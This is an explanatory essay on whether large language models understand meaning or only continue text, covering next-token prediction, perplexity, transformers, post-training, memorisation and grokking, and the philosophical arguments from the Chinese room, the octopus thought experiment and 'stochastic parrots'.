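# Do Language Models Understand Meaning, or Only Continue Text?

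## What does a language model do, and what would it mean for one to understand?

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems, and people have disagreed for years about what is going on when they do. Some think the models understand language and reason, at least to a degree. Others think they produce likely continuations of text like the text they learned from, and that only the reader understands the result. People often express this second view by saying "It is only autocomplete."

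*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins its survey of the debate with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever someone said to it. Machines now do this on almost any topic. People still disagree about whether the machines understand anything in doing so, partly because "understand" has several meanings and "only autocomplete" can stand for several different claims.

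### Predicting the next token

Software first splits a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. It chooses where to split based on statistics rather than grammar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the model receives the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

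Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at what comes next. Next-token prediction is the training that makes those guesses good. Take an example from Millière and Buckner, "To be or not to __". In the training text the next word is "be", and the training program scores the model on the probability it gave to that word and to nothing else. The score is called the loss:

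loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.9), about 0.105. If it gave "be" only 0.01, the loss is −ln(0.01), about 4.605, or roughly 44 times as much. An optimisation algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about *Hamlet*. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next, not on whether the text is true.

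Perplexity is the same measurement in a form that is easier to picture. To get it, average the loss over many tokens and raise e to that power. For the two cases above, the average is 2.355 and the perplexity is about 10.5, so a model with that average loss is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten or eleven equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In November 2026 OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity (that is, the average loss) for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test text came from OpenAI's own code and stayed out of the training data. On this code, which is fairly predictable text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which DoNews, in *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), converts to a choice among roughly 2.7 options.

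The loss is also linked to file compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) takes the logarithm to base 2 instead of base e, which makes the loss the number of bits needed to store the next token for someone who has the same model. A "be" that the model gave a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. Better prediction therefore means better compression, which is why some researchers describe training as squeezing a huge text into a much smaller set of regularities.

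To write text, a program picks one token from the model's list of probabilities, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on everything so far, including what the model has just written. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. If "be" has a probability of 0.9, about one random draw in ten gives something else, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

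### From word counts to transformers

Very different machines can do next-token prediction. The simplest, an n-gram model, counts word sequences. When n is 3, it records which words follow each pair of words in a body of text, and how often. If "not to" occurs 1,000 times and "be" follows it 150 times, the model gives "be" a probability of 0.15. Word suggestions on older phone keyboards worked much like this, and it is roughly what people picture when they hear "autocomplete".

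Counting models are limited because they predict the next word from only the last few. In "The keys to the cabinet __", a test sentence that Millière and Buckner take from research on grammar, the next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that counts three-word sequences uses only "the cabinet" to make its prediction, so it will tend to prefer "is". A longer window does not help much, since most strings of seven or eight words never occur in any collection of text, and a count of zero gives the model no basis for a prediction. Engineers later turned to recurrent neural networks, which keep a summary of the text and update it with each word. But the summary has a fixed size, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that over the length of a novel, details from the early chapters get compressed or overwritten.

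The transformer, a 2017 design that underlies all current large models, keeps earlier tokens available as the model processes text. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as a generic initial estimate of what the token contributes. In a step called attention, the model then computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes information from the relevant ones into its vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" might at first carry features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. Attention also lets a model connect "it" with the class rather than the student in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Each of the model's many layers runs many such operations in parallel. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector.

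Attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural past "cabinet" to the blank. The model works out how relevant one word is to another afresh for each text, using procedures it learned in training, rather than looking up a stored count. An n-gram model and a transformer can share a task and a loss but process text in almost entirely different ways. Anyone can read an n-gram model's whole procedure off its table of counts, but nobody can simply read a transformer's off its weights, and much of the disagreement is about what the transformer's procedure amounts to.

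### How developers make an assistant

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which in 2026 usually has several parts.

Developers first train the model further on example conversations, in which a request is followed by a good answer. Next, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks them, and training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in the successful ones. This last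 stage has grown large. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, describes a method meant to keep its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, improving over many thousands of reinforcement learning steps.

Models trained this way write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text, before the final answer. The trace can run to many pages for a hard problem, and Millière and Buckner report that models with traces consistently outperform those without on reasoning tasks. Most leading models also handle images and sound, which software converts into tokens like any others, and many work as agents. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a program interpreter, and feeds the results back in as text.

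"Autocomplete" describes how a base model learns and how all later models produce text, since even the most elaborate agent still generates one token at a time. The term leaves out post-training, reasoning traces, images and tools. It also hides a change in what the probabilities represent. In a base model, a probability of 0.9 for "be" is an estimate of how likely a text of this kind is to continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, the number is no longer such an estimate and is closer to a tendency to produce the word, shaped by which outputs earned a reward in training.

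People dispute how much the omitted parts matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's own figures can be read as evidence against this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The test set was small, and at least one critic suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much the omitted parts matter, using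 models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose over time, at about half the pace of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. If it does, perplexity captures a good part of recent progress but misses another good part.

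### The claims inside "only autocomplete"

A person who calls a model "only autocomplete" may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The objective claim is that a model trained to predict text can do nothing but predict text. It rests on the training objective, so nobody has to test the finished system to make it. Keller and Eisenmann cite the ethicist David Leslie, who argues that language models have no capacity for semantics, because they only "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely those strings are to appear together. Whether a training objective limits the trained system in this way is contested.

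The copying claim is that a model's output is stored or lightly recombined training text. Researchers who have the training documents can check a particular output against them.

The surface-pattern claim is that a model relies on word statistics and does not track what the text is about. People often confuse this with the copying claim, but a program can follow surface patterns without copying. For example, a program that makes every verb agree with the nearest noun can process sentences nobody has written before, though it takes no account of what they are about. To test the surface-pattern claim, researchers need either cases where the surface pattern and the subject matter lead to different answers, as with the keys and the cabinet, or a way to look inside the model.

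The no-meaning claim is that a model's words mean nothing to the model, however well it performs. Its defenders rely on views about what meaning is, often using thought experiments such as the Chinese room and the octopus. They can grant that a model writes original text, answers correctly and even keeps track of its subject without giving up the claim. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. Millière and Buckner note that the paper's core concern was meaning, though the phrase sounds like the copying claim and many people use it that way.

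Much confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether a model's text is new, whether its words mean anything, and whether the model understands them. A critic shows that a model has memorised a passage and concludes that its words are meaningless, or a defender shows that a model has written something new and concludes that it understands. Both conclusions need further argument.

### Four senses of "understand"

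In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort philosophers' and computer scientists' accounts of understanding into categories that correspond closely to four senses of the word.

Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly in new cases, regardless of the internal process. Representational understanding means having internal states that track what a text is about and that guide the output. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, and ignores air resistance. On a test that draws heavily on the times in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. A researcher who equates understanding with the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands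 falling objects better, while one who cares about internal states will choose EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance. The functional sense also favours EQUATION when properly applied, because it requires correct answers in new cases and LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table.

Some definitions combine the two. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defines understanding something as requiring an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to that thing, and supports reliable prediction.

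Grounded understanding requires words to be connected to things, perceptions or intentions outside language. A person's word "strawberry" traces back to actual strawberries, through that person's own tasting or through other speakers, and on this view that history is part of understanding the word. Conscious understanding includes an experience of grasping the meaning. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. Their framework treats a connection to the world and an experience as extra requirements that can be added to either an ability or an internal model.

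Suppose a language model is given the joke "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." It explains that "interest" means both curiosity and the money a bank pays on savings, and that the sentence works because both readings fit. Suppose also that it does as well on a hundred puns a comedian wrote last week, that researchers have found activity inside the model corresponding to each reading, and that the model no longer explains the joke correctly when they suppress the activity for one reading. The model learned from text alone, and nobody has any evidence that it finds anything funny.

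Asha and Tom accept all of this. Asha says that the model understands the joke, because understanding a pun means grasping its two readings and how they collide, and the model does this reliably with new puns. Tom says that it does not, because a being that has never been amused does not grasp what a joke is. No further test of the model will settle their disagreement, since Asha means functional and representational understanding and Tom means conscious understanding. Chen and colleagues describe four scientists in the same position, who argue over whether a system understands anxiety and cite evidence from its internals, test results, history and experience. The scientists talk past one another until they say which account of understanding they hold.

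Even after we settle on a sense of "understand", whether a model understands still depends on the facts. If the model could explain only famous puns, Asha would have to reconsider. It also helps to specify which system the question is about and what it is supposed to understand. An assistant that multiplies two long numbers by running a calculator program gets the product right every time, but this is evidence about the model and the calculator together, and may be only weak evidence about whether the model itself understands multiplication.

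### Competence and performance

Asha's sense of the word is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular test). Performance can understate competence, as when a tired speaker who knows English grammar garbles a sentence, or overstate it, as when a pupil who hasn't learned algebra passes a test after seeing the answer sheet.

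A language model can succeed at a task without understanding it, or fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Explanations of the old banker joke were probably in the training text, so a correct explanation is weak evidence of understanding. A better test would change the joke to "I used to be a gardener, but I lost interest", which removes the pun. A model that still brings up savings accounts has matched the sentence to the familiar joke. Millière and Buckner list two common reasons a model can succeed without the ability being tested. Test items may have leaked into the training data, or shallow patterns may happen to correlate with the right answers. On the other hand, a model that receives "appiness" as a single number may miscount the letter p in "unhappiness", but this error reflects the form of the input more than any ability to count.

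It is often hard to tell which kind of case one has. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that the person expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the standard version, but it often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably did not have theory of mind. Two years later Pi and colleagues examined the errors on Ullman's altered tests and tried stating what the alterations implied, for instance that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that the models had often lacked a fact of this kind and could work out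 the person's belief once they had it.

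## Does a model only recombine text it has seen?

Researchers can test two of the claims inside "only autocomplete" without first deciding what meaning is. The objective claim is a conclusion about what a model can do, based on how developers train it. The copying claim is about where a model's output comes from, and arithmetic is enough to check some of it.

### The redescription fallacy

Some people argue that because a model is trained to predict the next token, that is all it does, and it cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it.

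One is that it ignores post-training, whose later stages do not reward a good guess about how some document continued.

The other mistake, which applies even to a base model, is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it produced eyes, but describing an eye only in terms of reproduction would leave out that it sees. Similarly, the training loss scores a model's probabilities but does not specify how the model computes them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, agree that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model carries out the task.

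Facts about training still matter. Millière and Buckner accept that the objective and the data plausibly limit what a model can learn, and that complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem needs, can be used to prove that a given design cannot solve some problems. A proof that no text predictor could plan, for example, would vindicate part of the objective claim. But the fact that training rewards prediction does not by itself prove that a model cannot plan.

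### What good prediction requires

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the training objective, because they think predicting text well enough would require modelling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the example of a detective novel. Near the end, the detective gathers the suspects and announces that the murderer is ___. To give the right name a high probability, a reader has to work out who did it from the clues, alibis and motives, even though the task is still to predict the next token.

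Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, takes the argument further by claiming that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post from when GPT-4 was a leading model, reproduces a summary of his view. A scientist reports an experiment's result after running it, but a model predicting the report has to work out the result from the preceding text. Web pages also contain hashes, scrambled strings that a standard program computes from an input. The person who wrote the page ran the program, but the model has to predict the same string without it. Yudkowsky concludes that the prediction objective does not limit a model to human-level ability, and that a perfect predictor of the internet would be a superintelligence.

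The post agrees about the perfect predictor but denies that a language model could become one. A model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict. It uses as much to complete "The richest country in North America is the United States of ___" as to give the result of applying a hash program to "abc123" 500 times over. The second task needs far more computation, so the author expects the model to fail at it. The author found roughly this pattern when asking GPT-4 to multiply a three-by-three matrix by itself. GPT-4 got the answer right when it wrote out the steps, but got every number wrong when it had to give the result at once.

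Readers of the post replied that a fixed amount of computation can still be large. A larger network does more work per token, and a person with ten seconds to think is also limited. The author accepted much of this but doubted that training could ever find the hash procedure, because a slightly wrong procedure produces a completely wrong string, so the output wouldn't show whether gradual adjustments were getting close.

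That last point reveals a real gap in the argument from prediction, since training may never find an ability that would lower the loss. But the limit on computation per token comes from the network's design, not from the training objective, and it applies only to a single token. A model can spread a problem over thousands of tokens by writing a reasoning trace, or run a program that does the computation instead. The author thought that working in words was too inefficient to get far with truly hard problems, but the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that forecast.

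The detective novel is limited evidence of understanding, because solving the murder barely lowers a model's average loss. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that cannot tell the suspects apart gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss on the murderer's name is −ln(0.1), about 2.30. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Averaged over the whole book, that difference is 2.2/100,000, or about 0.00002. A model could lower its loss far more by predicting commas slightly better. It might also name the murderer without solving the case, either because its training text included a review of the book or because crime writers often pick an unlikely suspect.

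A defender can answer that a model can improve only so much by getting better at predicting commas. Once it has learned the easy regularities, more of its remaining error comes from tokens that depend on knowledge or inference, so it has to improve on those. This is plausible, and it explains why training on prediction could lead to surprising abilities, but not which abilities a particular model has. Perfect prediction would require solving the murder, but actual models predict imperfectly, and two of them can reach the same average loss by being good at different things. Patel (2026), introducing research on how to forecast a model's abilities, notes that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a given task.

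### OpenAI's loss figures and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki's post of November 2026 adds figures to the argument from prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had an average loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's own code, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

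Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 per token reduces perplexity from about 2.5 equally likely options per token to about 2.1. This small gain compounds across tokens. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, an improvement of 0.15 per token makes the probability the model gives the actual file e^150 times as high, or roughly 10^65 times. The improvement has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit a line to the figures that shows the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and under eight months at the second.

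The objective claim would make it hard to explain why better prediction of code goes along with new mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance people see. Still, the figures do not isolate what prediction contributed, because a finished model has also been through post-training. The theory also did not predict what would happen at a loss of 0.76. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

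On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's suggestion that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance before they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Its drawback is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

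| Model | Average loss on OpenAI's code | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts better than any of them but scores 12 points below o3. Faisal gives similar figures for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds the objection that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

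Kaplan's comparison is stronger evidence against the objective claim than Pachocki's curve. If these models only predicted text, models that predicted equally well should be about equally capable. Someone who holds the claim can limit it to base models, which it always fit better, but the narrower claim still involves the second mistake in the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model trained only to predict text that turns out to be able to translate or solve mathematical problems. It does these things by predicting text in the sense that a pianist plays a sonata by pressing keys.

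### Why no model can be a look-up table

A language model's ability might come entirely from stored text. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds every possible conversation of a limited length in a database. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. Blockhead would pass the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could be mistaken for a person's, but few people would call it intelligent. Block meant it as a counterexample to the test.

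Beckmann and Queloz describe a common sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Blockhead. They grant that the simplest explanation of a model's abilities is that it has no understanding.

A language model can't literally be a lookup table like Blockhead, because it has too little storage. Suppose that only ten tokens would be sensible at each point in a conversation, which is a low estimate because a typical model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. There are then 10 possible conversations of one token, 100 of two, and 10^100 of a hundred, which is about the length of a short paragraph. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A very large model, with a trillion parameters (its adjustable weights) stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each stored conversation needed only one bit, a table of that size could not cover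 all conversations longer than 13 tokens.

So a model that gives fitting answers in long, unfamiliar conversations cannot be finding them in a table and has to compute them in some more compact way. This greatly weakens the appeal to economy, because a table of conversations is simple to describe but enormous, and a rule that generates the right answers may be vastly smaller. Block's philosophical point still holds, since ruling out a table does not make good conversation a logical guarantee of intelligence.

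### How much a model can memorise

A sceptic can argue that a model might store its training text and stitch answers together from it, without needing a table of every possible conversation. The training text is finite, so the question is how much of it fits in the model.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If its training text is three trillion words long, at about six characters a word, counting the space, the text takes up 18 terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the model. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still be over a hundred times too big. The model could then hold at most about 0.9% of it, and only if the weights were used for nothing else.

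This shows that such a model has not stored its training text as a whole, but it could still store a large amount of text. In this example, 0.9% is about 27 billion words, or 270,000 novels of 100,000 words each, so it is not surprising when a model recites a chapter.

The argument from size gets weaker as models grow. A trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes, which could in principle hold all the compressed text from the example, though developers also tend to train larger models on more text. For the largest models, the question is therefore how much text they do store rather than how much they could. Millière and Buckner cite Morris and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models can memorise only a limited amount, and Prashanth and colleagues (2025) for the finding that they memorise some training sequences word for word.

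The copying claim is true of some output, and a long exact match is the clearest sign of it. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens identical to a passage in a book. If the passage had not influenced its training and there were ten equally likely continuations at each step, the chance of matching all 50 tokens would be about 1 in 10^50. Even for very predictable text, with only 2.7 options per token, it would be around 1 in 10^21. The match can't be a coincidence, so the training text must have included the passage or something that quotes it. A match of five or six words is not evidence of copying, since people often reuse phrases of that length.

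Memorisation should also be uneven. If a speech from *Hamlet* appears 5,000 times in the training text, memorising it lowers the loss in 5,000 places, while memorising a blog post that appears once lowers it in only one. Training should therefore favour memorising much-quoted text and learning general rules for the rest. If so, testing a model on scripture and Shakespeare will exaggerate how much it copies, while testing it only on obscure prose may miss the copying altogether.

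### When is an output new?

Models also write text that is not in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out, citing a 2025 study by Padmakumar and colleagues. This refutes the strictest form of the claim that models only copy, but novelty alone is a small achievement. An n-gram model also produces new sentences, by joining runs of words from different documents, and so does a program that picks words at random. New text is more significant when it is also good and could not have been produced by splicing old text.

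Researchers can test whether a model only recombines text it was trained on by controlling what that text contains. In a study described by Millière and Buckner, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which each subject stood next to its verb. Such text might include "the keys are" and "the cabinet is", but never "the keys to the cabinet are". Every example therefore fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the word just before it. A model that only recombined fragments of its training text would write "the keys to the cabinet is", because that text included "cabinet is". The trained models instead made the verb agree with the subject, even when many words came between the two.

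This is better evidence against the copying claim than any amount of unusual prose from a chatbot, because the researchers knew what the model had not seen. But it concerns only one rule of grammar and leaves open whether models generalise as well when they reason.

Critics also explain a model's abilities by pointing to its training data. Millière and Buckner cite the researcher Anna Rogers's point that once a model has shown an ability, people can often trace it to features of the training text. In their own example, a model's plausible chess moves are not very mysterious if it learned from thousands of recorded games.

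Tracing a model's abilities to its training data weakens claims that they emerge from nowhere, but it doesn't show that the model is copying. A chess game can go in about 69 trillion ways in the first five moves by each player. Most of these are silly, but even sensible games soon reach positions that appear in no recorded game, so there is no recorded move to copy. A model that still suggests sensible moves has learned something from the games that applies outside them. Similarly, if a person learned chess by studying old games, those games would explain where their ability came from whether they had memorised openings or grasped the value of controlling the centre.

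### Interpolation and grokking

More careful sceptics claim that models interpolate, rather than that they copy text literally. Millière and Buckner explain interpolation as making predictions for cases similar enough to the training examples, and extrapolation as making predictions where those examples give little or no support. On the sceptics' view, models mostly succeed at interpolation but are unreliable at extrapolation. Their main evidence is that small changes in a task's wording or structure can make performance collapse.

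Whether a model only interpolates between similar examples depends largely on what "similar" means. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so a model may well never have seen 4,817 + 2,966. It may have seen 4,817 + 2,965, which looks almost the same, but copying that answer would give 7,782 instead of 7,783. To be right every time, the model needs a procedure that carries digits. Reliable addition of new numbers therefore goes beyond interpolation if "similar" means "looks alike". It counts as interpolation if "similar" means "can be solved by the same method", but so does most of a good accountant's work. The criticism is damaging only in the first sense, and there it has to be tested task by task.

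A network trained on prediction can go from storing examples to learning a method. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a case in which a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed to be only memorising its examples, but it later became good at examples it had never seen. This effect is now known as grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

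Clock arithmetic provides a simple example. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and there are 144 such sums. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on 100 of them and holds back the other 44. At first the network memorises its examples, so it gets all 100 right but does no better than chance on the rest, or about 4 out of 44. As training continues, nothing seems to change for a long time. Then the network begins to get the held-back sums right as well, and soon gets nearly all of them.

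Beckmann and Queloz report that this shift usually comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule. This is hard to explain if models only match stored patterns. However, the best-known demonstrations use small networks and artificial tasks. They show that training can replace memory with a rule, but not how often this happens in a chatbot.

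Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the cruder mechanisms remain. The same model can recite some passages from memory, use word counts and rough shortcuts for others, and apply a general rule to the rest. They suggest asking which mechanism handles a given task in a given model, rather than whether models as a class memorise or understand. A model that has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve may still have a method for larger numbers, as most adults do.

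The argument from the training objective fails because the way developers trained a model does not settle what it can do. It is still reasonable to suspect that a model trained on text will be weak where text is a poor guide. Models do copy some passages, especially famous ones, but the claim that their output in general is copied is false. Anyone who wants to use a model's success as evidence of ability still has to rule out memorization first.

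The linguist Emily Bender can accept nearly all of this and reply that new output is still a remix of other people's words. That reply depends on whether a system that learned only from words could have learned what they mean, and has little to do with how much text the model has stored.

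## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

The reply that new text is only a remix depends on an older idea, that a system can handle words well without knowing what any of them mean. Philosophers were debating whether this is true of computers in general long before large language models existed.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine someone who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with rule books written in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules give as a reply, and pushes the answers back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. If one slip asks whether a beef stew would suit a vegetarian, the person can reply that it wouldn't, without knowing that either slip is about food.

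Searle argued that a computer running a program, like the person in his Chinese room, handles symbols according to their shape. The person follows the program perfectly but doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. He assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so no test score can count against his argument.

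The usual objection, known as the systems reply, is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, books and notes. The person only does the job of a processor chip, and nobody thinks a chip understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and leave the room, and would then be the whole system but still not understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply think the same problem remains when the system is inside one person's head. If asked in English what the slip about the stew said, the person has no idea, but if asked in Chinese, they give an answer that shows a good grasp of stews and vegetarians. The two sides disagree about which answer shows whether there is understanding.

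Searle's argument also relies on intuition about a process nobody can picture. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one per second without a break would take about 500 years to produce one token and about 50,000 years to write a short paragraph. What that person understands is a poor guide to the process as a whole. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but it gives no reason to think that something does.

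### Grounding and the octopus

Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get a meaning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. In his example, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some words to what the learner perceives. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having seen a zebra. So on Harnad's account, a learner can get a great deal from text, provided they have grounded some words in another way.

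Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, pixels or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out that the speaker wants a particular window open.

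They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use an expression. Conventional meaning helps a listener work out what the speaker intends, but often isn't enough by itself. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that they want you to put a hand inside your coat. They think conventional meaning must also connect words to something outside language, because it must allow people to check whether a sentence is true.

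Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

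The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave the same emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

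The argument behind the octopus story is that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and the training text contains only the words. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation, so more text doesn't help. Two plainer examples make the same point. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on a large website, with no compiler and no record of what any program outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture.

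Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn. In one, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another, babies learning English learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. These studies are good evidence about children but much weaker evidence about machines, which learn by a different method and from far more words than a child ever hears.

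Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two claims. The first, like Searle's, is that the octopus's words mean nothing to it. The second, which Searle did not make, is that its performance will break down. That prediction now looks weak, because current chatbots give sensible answers about bears, sticks and catapults. But the argument concerns systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller exclude systems with further training on, for example, reading tests, because marking some pieces of text as answers to others adds information about meaning. Current assistants fall outside the argument as stated because they have had post-training and are also trained on images. The success of a 2026 assistant therefore doesn't refute the argument, and a critic who uses the octopus to show that the assistant understands nothing must also argue that the later training adds too little.

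### What "stochastic parrot" meant

A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument a slogan, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and without any reference to meaning. As in the octopus thought experiment, their reason is that training data is only form, so the model has no access to meaning.

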